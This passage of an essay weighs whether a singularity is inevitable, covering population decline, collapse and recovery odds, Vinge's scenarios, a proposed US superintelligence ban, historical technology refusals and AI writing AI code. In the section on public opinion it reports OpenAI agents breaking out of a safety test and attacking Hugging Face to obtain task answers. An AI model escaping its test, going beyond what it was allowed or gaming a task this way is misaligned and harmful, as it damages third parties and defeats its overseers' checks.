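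Others expect the peak about 30 years sooner. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think humanity's birth rate has probably fallen below the level needed to replace the population. They separated a worldwide trend from the local trends in 236 countries and territories. The local trend was downward in 219 of them, and none was levelling off. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson, in *Why has the number of births declined everywhere, all at once?*, that world population will start to fall in 2055. It will keep growing until then partly because the large generations born in earlier decades are still having children.

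The number of researchers could fall sooner than the number of people, because the population is shrinking first in several countries that do a lot of research. According to Rhein-Zeitung, the population has already begun to fall in 63 countries and territories, including Japan and China, and China could lose more than half its people by the end of the century. That would be a decline of about 0.9% a year, close to the rate in Jones's example. For now, other countries can make up for the loss by training more researchers.

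Most AI forecasts concern much earlier dates. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI systems will complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2029 if past trends continue, or by 2033 if growth in computing slows. Such a system may not have reached the takeover point, which also requires machines to choose research problems and run laboratories and factories. If reaching that point took another 20 years, it would still happen before either estimate of the population peak. If it took another 50 years, it would happen at about the time of the United Nations' peak and almost 30 years after Fernández-Villaverde's.

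AI systems already do some original research. McDonald reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous mathematical problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has made its own code more efficient, which cut the company's server costs by 20%. Hanson's doubts about AI predate these results, and his "off chance" now looks much too low.

Research would also continue after the peak. If the number of researchers then fell by 1% a year, there would still be about three-quarters as many 29 years later. Population decline therefore probably wouldn't keep people from reaching a takeover point that is achievable in the 2030s or 2040s at the current pace, but it could keep them from reaching one that needs another century or two of broad progress. A believer in inevitability can reasonably answer Jones by pointing to recent AI, but that answer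 works only if machines take over before the supply of researchers runs down, so it depends on the pace of human progress.

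## The collapse of civilisation and whether lost progress returns

A collapse would destroy some existing knowledge, along with the people and institutions that use it, whereas a shrinking population would at first leave most of that knowledge in place. In *Theories and Models*, Roman quotes the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established social and political complexity. Chalmers counted disasters among his defeaters. Someone who thinks a singularity is inevitable has to hold that people would recover from every such disaster.

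### Vinge's futures without a singularity

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a lecture at the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) considered what might happen instead. As in 2005, he regarded a singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". But he thought many catastrophes were plausible, and he did not claim that a singularity was likelier than all of them together.

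All his alternatives begin with the Age of Failed Dreams, a fuller version of his 2005 scenario in which unmanageable software eventually holds back hardware and research too. For example, a bug in an automatic air traffic system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Customers stop paying for faster chips because nobody can exploit them, so Moore's law ends before chips reach any physical limit. In 2040, in this scenario, ageing enthusiasts in retirement homes ask what happened to the singularity.

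So far, the boom in AI chips has been the opposite of this scenario. But the scenario shows how a failure in one field could spread to the fields that depend on it, the reverse of Bostrom's idea that progress in one area makes progress in others easier.

Vinge thought discoveries were piling up faster than people could understand them, so one possible comfort of stagnation was that people might catch up. But they would still face the threats of war and environmental damage, without superintelligence to help. He then described three ways the next tens of thousands of years could go.

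In "A Return to MADness", a scenario from Vinge's lecture, environmental stress drives countries back to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. One "bad afternoon" they launch their missiles, and the survivors fall back to the Stone Age and gradually die out. Vinge was sceptical of the most famous predictions about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. But he noted that military planners keep raising the level of damage they consider acceptable, and he could think of no other threat in which humans put so much talent into destroying themselves.

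In "The Golden Age", the optimistic alternative, population falls peacefully to about 3 billion, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and progress continues slowly for thousands of years. Vinge thought that even here the species would become "something greater", perhaps 20,000 or 50,000 years from now. As in Hanson's objection to Chalmers, that change might be too gradual to count as a singularity.

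Vinge thought "The Wheel of Time" was the most probable of the three scenarios. In it, disasters keep happening, and civilisation collapses or is set back and then recovers. The most important people are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who recover lost tools from the remains of earlier societies.

Vinge presented the Wheel of Time as a future without a singularity, although its repeated recoveries seem at first to support the inevitability claim. People regain what their ancestors had, but those ancestors had not learned to build machines that could take over research. To reach a singularity, people must go further than the last civilisation did, and do so before the next disaster.

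Vinge admitted that he knew almost nothing about how deep or long such cycles would be. He asked whether full recovery from a major catastrophe was even possible. There is some historical evidence, but only from disasters that affected part of the world.

### What earlier collapses destroyed

Around 1200 BC, several states in the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades. The Hittite empire in present-day Turkey broke up, attackers burned the trading city of Ugarit, and the palaces that had run much of Mycenaean Greece's economy fell into ruin. Historians still disagree about how much drought, earthquakes, invasion and the breakdown of trade each contributed.

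Greek scribes had used a script called Linear B, mainly for palace accounts. When the palaces disappeared, so did the need for accounts, and the Greeks went without writing for about 400 years. They started writing again in the eighth century BC by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people on the coast of present-day Lebanon who had never lost writing. The Greeks did not recover Linear B, which nobody could read again until 1952.

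The western Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century AD. The city of Rome had about a million people during the first two centuries AD and did not pass that number again until the 1930s, according to the endnotes of *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill. By this measure, recovery took more than 1,700 years. But a city's size is a poor guide to technology, and ancient Rome could feed a million people partly because its empire sent it grain.

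Concrete is a better test. In a draft on recovery from collapse written in 2019 and 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez notes that builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824. Roman examples such as the Pantheon were standing the whole time, so people evidently can't always reproduce an old technology by looking at it. Alexander Rose, the head of the Long Now Foundation, says in the foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* that an aqueduct is useless without a society to maintain it.

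Much of what western Europe lost survived elsewhere. The eastern half of the Roman Empire lasted until 1453. Between the eighth and twelfth centuries, the largest libraries in the Muslim world held hundreds of thousands of books, while the largest in western Europe held fewer than a thousand. The historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe benefited in the long run because the empire never returned, since competition among many small states encouraged innovation. If he is right, the fall of Rome may have made modern technology arrive earlier.

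The people of Tasmania were cut off by the sea and had no neighbours to learn from. They made fewer and fewer bone tools until they stopped altogether about 3,500 years ago. They also stopped eating fish, which had once been a major food. When Captain Cook's men offered them fresh fish in 1777, the Tasmanians reacted with disgust but accepted bread.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains this by population size. Most learners end up slightly worse than their teacher, so a skill survives only if somebody occasionally matches or improves on the teacher. Suppose one learner in a thousand does. With 5,000 learners, the chance that nobody will is less than 1%. With 100, it is about 90%, and the skill will probably get a little worse with each generation.

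Archaeologists disagree about whether this is what happened. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and other game provided more food for less work, and they may have stopped making bone tools because they no longer needed them. If so, Tasmania is poor evidence that small populations forget useful skills. The Torres Islands, in present-day Vanuatu, are a clearer example because the islanders almost certainly still needed boats. Rodriguez cites a 1912 account of how they lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave.

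These cases make recovery look likely after a regional collapse, since people elsewhere keep the knowledge and can pass it on. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have to rely on what remained in their own ruins and memories.

### What survivors would have to work with

A worldwide catastrophe could leave anywhere from billions of survivors to almost none. Luke Kemp, in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, cites estimates that a full-scale nuclear war could cause more than five billion casualties. Rodriguez estimated in 2019 that a war between Russia and NATO would kill about 51 million people. Much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about famine, because scientists disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. Even if five billion people died, more people would survive than were alive in 1960, shortly after engineers built the first integrated circuits.

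In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews, Rodriguez describes worse cases. A pandemic might kill half of humanity but leave buildings and machines intact. A nuclear winter might kill 90%, and nuclear and biological weapons together might kill 99.99%, leaving about 800,000 people. If the survivors lived in scattered groups with little contact, each group could face the problem Henrich describes.

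Books would give survivors a great advantage over Stone Age Tasmanians. Rodriguez counts about 700,000 libraries in countries that have no nuclear weapons and no alliance with a nuclear power. MacAskill's notes give a more cautious minimum of 230,000. Books can last for centuries in a dry climate. After the Second World War, the president of Harvard asked his chief librarian about microfilming the most important printed works and burying copies around the country. They considered copying 500,000 volumes but dropped the plan, partly because they expected libraries in small university towns to survive.

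Books would let survivors skip many discoveries that originally took centuries. Knowing that germs cause disease, they could boil water and wash their hands, and they could read about crop rotation instead of rediscovering it. Rodriguez thinks survivors could farm about as efficiently as Britain did after its agricultural revolution, with each farm worker feeding five other people. That would free many people for other work. But books are a poor substitute for practice in medicine, engineering and laboratory science, and much of the skill in these fields would die with the people who have it.

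Survivors could also melt down scrap metal instead of mining ore, and copy the threads of old screws instead of repeating the two or three centuries of work that produced the first precise ones. In the 1980s, a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

MacAskill's favourite example of resilience is Hiroshima. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he says that 30% of homes had electricity again within two weeks of the atomic bomb, and that a bank 380 metres from the centre of the blast reopened within two days. He adds in his notes that the bank paid out money on trust because the fire had destroyed most of its records. The city had regained its pre-war population by 1955. But Hiroshima, like Greece and Rome, recovered with help from outside, since other parts of Japan could supply workers and materials.

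### Fuel and supply chains

Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, thinks fuel might be the hardest problem. During the Industrial Revolution, steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, the coal was used to make iron, and the iron was used to build more steam engines. Early engines wasted most of their fuel, and engineers learned to improve them only by building and running many. Without cheap coal, this process might never start.

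Dartnell says people could "maybe" industrialise without fossil fuels, "but it would be extremely difficult". Charcoal can replace coal in steelmaking, as it does in parts of Brazil, and wind and water can generate electricity. He thinks wood and renewable power together might be enough if the population stayed fairly small. But fewer people would also come up with fewer ideas.

But much easily reached coal remains. According to *What We Owe the Future*, surface deposits still held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, slightly more than the 7,400 exajoules of fossil energy the world used between 1800 and 1980. The North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in Wyoming alone holds over half as much energy as the whole world used between 1800 and 1850.

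On these figures, enough surface coal remains for one more industrialisation to roughly the technology of 1980, but probably not for a second at the same scale. A smaller population could make the coal last longer, but less will remain if people keep mining it before any collapse. Other losses are easier to work around. For example, miners have taken most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur, but survivors could extract sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral.

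Modern products also depend on long supply chains. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore and producing the plastic himself, but it worked for only thirty seconds. The writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in the same Long Now Foundation article, points out that even tools as simple as the hammer and the saw are each needed to make the other. Advanced AI needs chip factories and a large, steady supply of power, which are among the last things a recovering society could rebuild. Until it did, surviving copies of AI software would be useless.

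### How long recovery might take

Rodriguez gives the most detailed estimates. She assumes that survivors have returned to hunting and gathering and asks how soon they would have industry again. She expects farming to return quickly because, once the climate stabilised after the last ice age, people in several separate regions invented it within about 5,000 years of one another.

Industry is harder to judge, because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. This does not prove that it was a fluke, because it then spread too fast for any other region to industrialise independently. Some historians think the Roman Empire came close. Song-dynasty China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. These cases might mean that industry was bound to appear somewhere before long, or that growth usually stops before reaching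 it.

Rodriguez's best guess is that a farming society would take about 10,000 years on average to industrialise if it had to start with no help from the past. If Britain was very lucky, the average would be nearer 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster survivors could do it:

| What differs after a collapse | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
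| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast. That gives a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years for recovery and a pessimistic guess of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, and Rodriguez calls this part very speculative. The other factors multiply to between about 0.5 and 9, so without this part an industrial society would take between roughly 1,100 and 18,000 years to return, even if Britain's industrialisation was not especially lucky. Institutions may also be what a collapse is most likely to destroy, since Tainter defines collapse as the loss of social and political complexity.

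To turn these times into odds, Rodriguez asks whether people would recover before a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, killed them all. Her figures fit a simple race between two events, each with a constant chance of happening every year. If recovery takes T years on average and extinction would take E years on average, then

chance of recovering first = E / (E + T)

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the natural risk of human extinction from how long humans have already survived. The long record of the genus *Homo* suggests a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, a population that needed 30,000 years to recover would survive that long about 97% of the time. The shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone shows only that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. If the risk were that high, the same population would survive long enough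 only 32% of the time.

Rodriguez's headline range of 97% to 99.99% is based on the lower risk and leaves out dangers that people create. With the 0.1% yearly risk from the earlier invented example, E is 1,000 years, and a recovery that takes 3,700 years on average would succeed about 21% of the time. Survivors without advanced weapons might face a much smaller risk, but it would grow as they rebuilt.

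When Rodriguez published the draft more than two years later, she said she had become somewhat more pessimistic, mainly because extreme climate change might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. MacAskill roughly estimates a 95% chance of recovery if survivors have accessible coal and 90% if they do not.

These estimates cover the return of industry, not the development of machines that can do research. After Britain industrialised, the world took about two centuries to develop today's AI, during which its population grew roughly eightfold and it burned large amounts of cheap fuel. A recovered society with fewer people and less fuel might industrialise and then stop advancing technologically.

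### Trying again after each collapse

Believers in inevitability can accept that any one attempt may fail, because people can try again. Suppose that each civilisation has a 30% chance of reaching the takeover point, a 60% chance of collapsing and later recovering, and a 10% chance of ending permanently. The first civilisation succeeds 30% of the time. A second one exists in 60% of cases and again succeeds 30% of the time, which adds 18%. The third adds 10.8%, and so on. The total is

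0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 75%

In each cycle, a civilisation reaches the takeover point, ends for good, or collapses and recovers. The eventual chance of reaching the takeover point therefore depends only on how likely that is compared with a permanent end, here three to one. Collapses followed by recovery affect the date but not the odds, as long as the chances stay the same in every cycle.

These chances may change from one civilisation to the next, because each uses up coal and other resources that the next would need. Suppose the chance of recovery halves each time, from 60% to 30% to 15%, with each drop added to the chance of a permanent end. The chance that a second civilisation exists is still 60%, but the chance of a third is only 18% and of a fourth 2.7%. The total chance of success is then about 54%.

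| Takeover point reached | Collapse and recovery | Permanent end | Eventual chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 69% | 1% | 97% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 75% |
| 30% | 60%, halving each time | 10%, rising each time | 54% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 89% | 10% | 9% |

Reaching the takeover point is certain only in the case with no permanent ends, and that case assumes that the chance of success stays at 30% in every cycle. If the chance halved with each cycle, to 15%, 7.5% and so on, people could collapse and recover forever and still have a 51% chance of never reaching the takeover point.

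The calculation also assumes that the cycles are independent, but they might all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. In the first, the takeover point is fairly easy to reach, and each civilisation has a 60% chance of reaching it, a 30% chance of recovering from a collapse and a 10% chance of ending. In the second, the takeover point is out of reach, and each civilisation has a 90% chance of recovery and a 10% chance of ending. On average, the first civilisation has the same chances as before: 30% for takeover, 60% for recovery and 10% for ending. But the chance of eventually reaching the takeover point is only 43%, because in the second case no number of attempts would help.

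MacAskill also argues that a society that has collapsed once has reason to expect a higher risk of collapse than its predecessor did. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk of collapse in the coming century is only 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 40%. The overall risk is then about 5%. If civilisation does collapse, the 40% figure becomes much more believable, and the risk of a second collapse after recovery is about 33%.

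Vinge's remedy was to establish self-sufficient settlements in space so that humanity would not depend on a single planet. Each settlement could have its own history, he argued, and learn from the others' disasters. If three settlements each had an independent 75% chance of reaching the takeover point, the chance that at least one would reach it would be over 98%.

But building such a settlement is very hard. Zach Weinersmith, who researched space settlement for a book, told 80,000 Hours that a Mars colony would probably need about a million people, or many more, to survive without Earth. The lowest figure he found was 100,000, which assumed big advances in AI and robotics. If a settlement needs machines that capable, people may not be able to build one until they are close to the takeover point, too late for it to protect them from most of the collapses that might happen on the way.

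## A legal ban and whether people could refuse for good

People could also stop short of a singularity on purpose, with their population, factories and libraries intact. Chalmers thought disinclination and active prevention were most likely to stop one, though he doubted that people could keep up prevention indefinitely. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a detailed plan for prevention that Congress has not passed.

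### What the Act would forbid

The Act would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence in the United States. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader and would have covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

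The narrower wording leaves out machines that only equal people, which might be enough to reach the takeover point. But the Act also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that the Act lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, which comes close to a legal definition of the takeover point. Another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and companies could not use one internally.

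Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use, since the sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If that is right, people would have to give up an ability they already have, which is harder than never acquiring it. Companies would lose products that earn them money, and engineers would still know how to make them. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. That bill would directly target the mechanism in Good's argument, but lawmakers would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the present Act uses once without defining.

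The Act would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twice that many, so the definition would have covered it. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving the posts empty. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build advanced AI and the department's approval before releasing it.

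The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets, and people who broke the law recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors' press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compares these prison terms with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to the release, the department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That power might be useless when it was needed, because a system able to disempower humanity could presumably resist a government department, so the ban has to work before anyone builds one.

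The Act's immediate prospects are poor. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. But bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027, and they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He seems to have meant AI in general, which he prefers to call "super intelligence".

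### Whether somebody else would get there first

Vinge objected in 1993 that forbidding an advance merely ensures that somebody else gets it first, and this objection would apply to a ban only in the United States. The Act addresses this by making a worldwide ban the goal of American foreign policy, which the government would pursue through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. There is a little movement toward a ban outside the United States. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both the United States and Britain. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

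Vinge's objection is about who arrives first, so it could be correct even if a ban caused a long delay. Suppose American companies are ten years from the takeover point and their nearest rival is two years behind them. If the Americans stop and the rival keeps its pace, the rival arrives in 12 years, a delay of only two years. But the rival might slow down without American research to copy and American chips to buy. At half its old speed, it would need 24 years. The rival would still arrive first, but 14 years later than the Americans would have.

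Trump told the United Nations that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, American companies could stop for some time before anyone overtook them, and negotiators could use that time to seek an agreement.

Whether other countries would agree depends on what they think they would gain by building alone. In the earlier example, two rivals who trust each other both refrain if each prefers joint restraint to winning. Some heads of AI companies say they have this preference. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei, who was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These promises are easy to make while nobody expects the condition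 to be met. But if they are sincere, inspectors who could confirm that everyone had stopped would remove much of the pressure to race.

Trump described the other kind of rivalry when he told the United Nations, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." A government that believes this would rather win than see everyone stop, so trust is not enough. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, urged his industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If Fisher and Severini are right that this assumption feeds the race, persuading people to drop it would make an agreement easier to reach.

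### Guns in Japan

Japan is the best-known example of a country that turned away from a useful weapon. Portuguese travellers brought firearms there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. By 1575 guns were important in battle. After the Tokugawa family became Japan's military rulers in 1603, the government restricted gunmaking to licensed workshops and bought few guns itself. A rebellion in 1637 and 1638 saw the last large-scale fighting with firearms for more than 200 years. Japanese guns then changed little until American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to the country's ports. Within 15 years, Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with imported rifles.

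Noel Perrin, in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), presents Japan's move away from guns as a choice. Japan had a large warrior class that valued swordsmanship and disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a nobleman from a distance. It could safely make this choice because its islands were hard to invade. Perrin, writing during the Cold War, wanted to show that people can move away from a dangerous technology without giving up progress elsewhere.

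Specialists in Japanese history have disputed much of this. Conrad Totman argued in a review that peace explains the decline better, since a country without wars needs few new guns. David Howell shows in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that villagers kept many licensed guns for hunting and for scaring animals away from their crops. Feudal lords also kept guns in their armouries. On this account, the Japanese never gave up firearms, and their rulers had little reason to improve them.

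A refusal can last for two centuries if Perrin is right, but if his critics are, the case is little evidence of whether people can refuse something they still badly want. Either way, it fits Vinge's argument quite well, because foreigners who had continued to improve their weapons eventually forced the Japanese to catch up. A worldwide ban would leave no outsiders to apply that pressure. It would be more like the peace within Japan, where one government was strong enough to stop more than 200 feudal lords from arming against one another, but no government has that power over the world's major states.

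### Edited embryos

Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly permitted it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless did this in 2018, in an attempt to make twin girls resistant to HIV. A third child was later born from the same project. Scientists around the world condemned the work, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

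This is evidence against Vinge. A country that improved its children's health or intelligence might gain an advantage over others, yet governments have mostly refused embryo editing even though no binding worldwide treaty requires them to, and no rival rushed to follow He Jiankui. But the temptation is weaker than with AI. Embryo editing may cause unintended mutations, and any advantage to a country would take decades to appear, whereas a company that automates its research could benefit within months. The refusal is also recent and may not last. In 2025 an American company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

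The ban on germline editing also survived a violation. The three edited children did not make it easier for others to edit more, so governments could punish the offender and keep the ban. A ban on machines that can take over research may not survive its first serious failure, because the machines could go on improving themselves or help their owners evade the authorities. Germline editing therefore supports the idea that people can refuse a technology for years, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so without a single exception.

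### Grace's list

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, collected more cases in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) to answer people who said that nobody can slow a technology with great economic value. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and many kinds of medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace points out that countries often hold back without a formal agreement, because of ethical rules, public fear or caution among researchers.

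Her list refutes the simple claim that people always develop whatever is valuable, but its cases don't all count equally against the inevitability claim. Several of the refusals are partial, since many countries use nuclear power and farmers in the Americas grow a great deal of genetically modified food. The vaccine restriction ended, so it was a delay. A list of refusals that still hold also leaves out the ones that people abandoned. Many people objected to in vitro fertilisation before the first IVF birth in 1978, but it soon became an ordinary medical treatment. The list of AI winters has the opposite bias, since people remember the stalled fields that recovered.

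Biological weapons, which Grace also mentions, offer a closer test of Vinge's argument because they involve military rivals. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and most countries later signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly expanded its programme. So a rival did get ahead, as Vinge would predict. But the United States did not resume its programme, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. Grace allows that such weapons may not be very useful. People have found it easiest to refuse technologies they could do without, and military planners are unlikely to see superintelligence that way.

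### Chips, data centres and public opinion

A ban on advanced AI would have some practical advantages over these earlier refusals. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Governments could control both without searching every laboratory. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, because they use nearly a gigawatt of power and are visible from space. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect against the dangers of AI.

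People can also slow AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, just as Vinge thought they could speed it up without wanting superintelligence. Landes reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in the November elections and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and pressure on local services. Such votes may only move data centres elsewhere.

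Shared fear of AI would make a ban easier to keep, and an accident could strengthen that fear. When Sanders announced the Act, he cited a case in which more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety test and attacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their task, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But if a ban works, fear may fade, and people who have never seen a dangerous machine could come to see the law as expensive and outdated.

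Methods that need less computing are the most persistent threat to a ban. Every year, developers have found ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If the number needed falls by two-thirds a year, roughly the rate that Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations today would need 10²⁵ in a little over four years. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, could already perform that many in nine or ten months. They would use around 1.5 megawatts, less than a five-hundredth of the power of the largest sites, so inspectors might not notice them. A ban that stopped most AI research would slow improvement in these methods, but general progress in computing and mathematics would continue, and Bostrom's completion conjecture suggests that it would gradually make the forbidden step easier.

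### How long a refusal can last

Suppose that a worldwide ban has a 1% chance of failing each year. The chance that it survives t years is 0.99^t, which falls to one half when

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 years

The yearly risk stays at 1% only if the ban never gets easier or harder to keep. It would rise if people became less afraid or the methods got cheaper, and fall if people got used to the ban or inspection improved.

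| Yearly chance of failure | Years until the odds are even | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, rising by 5% a year | 30 | almost none | 0% |
| Steady 1% | 69 | 37% | 0% |
| Steady 0.1% | 693 | 90% | 0% |
| 1%, shrinking by 1% a year | 118 | 53% | 37% |
| 1%, shrinking by 2% a year | never | 65% | 61% |

The number of possible builders also matters. If five countries could build the machines, and each had an independent 1% chance per year of breaking the ban, the chance that at least one had broken it would reach 50% after only about 14 years. If inspectors caught and stopped nine in ten breaches before anyone reached the takeover point, the chance of a breach they failed to stop would take about 138 years to reach 50%.

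Refusal is a psychological limit, and it lasts only as long as people want it or obey those who do. Such limits can last a very long time. Tasmanians may have chosen not to eat fish for more than 3,000 years, but they had no neighbours who ate fish and prospered.

Given unlimited time, a refusal with a constant yearly risk of failure is a drag, while one whose risk shrinks quickly enough might become a cap. Nobody living under a ban could tell which kind it was, because however long it had held, it might still fail later and turn out to have been a drag.

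A ban can also prevent a singularity without lasting for ever, because something else may permanently end technological progress while the ban still holds. If the ban has a steady 1% chance of failing each year, and the yearly chance of such a permanent end is 0.1%, there is about a 9% chance that progress ends permanently before the ban fails. If the ban's yearly chance of failing is also 0.1%, that rises to 50%. Anyone who expects a refusal to break down eventually is therefore also assuming that humanity will outlast it.

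### What a temporary ban is for

In most arguments for a temporary ban, the purpose is to make superintelligence safer if people one day build it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Act, said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Common Dreams. If researchers could lower that chance during a pause, the delay might be worthwhile.

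For example, suppose that building superintelligence now would carry a 20% chance of ending humanity. Suppose also that each year of safety research during a ban reduces this danger by 5% of what remains, while other disasters carry a 0.1% yearly risk of a permanent end. The chance of a safe arrival after waiting t years is then

e^(−0.001t) × (1 − 0.2e^(−0.05t))

The chance of a good outcome is 80% with no wait and peaks at about 94% after a 46-year wait. Beyond that, the risk of disaster while waiting outweighs the remaining gains in safety. In this example, a ban delays a singularity but makes it more likely to go well. Waiting is worthwhile at first as long as research reduces the danger by more than about 0.4% a year.

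Researchers might not manage even that without advanced systems to study. The Act would forbid possession of any system with a precursor trait, so it could obstruct some of the safety work its supporters want. Chips might also keep improving during a ban, so many more companies could build superintelligence, and build it faster, once the ban ended. To use the time well, a government would have to allow some supervised research on dangerous systems, and each exception would give somebody the means to break the ban.

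## AI research done by AI and whether it could go on without human progress

A slump, a shrinking population, a collapse or a ban could keep people from reaching the takeover point. Even if they reach it, a singularity still requires machines to keep improving machines quickly. By late 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research to provide some evidence about how well that might work.

### How much of the research machines do

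Code is the easiest part of AI research to measure. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's own software, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports a similar share at Google, where human developers review the code. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that some engineers at the two companies said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of their code.

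By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic itself thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. According to a note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, AI may need more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, and much of the extra code may be low-stakes work that nobody would have done before. Research needs computing power as well as labour, and one METR researcher guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double.

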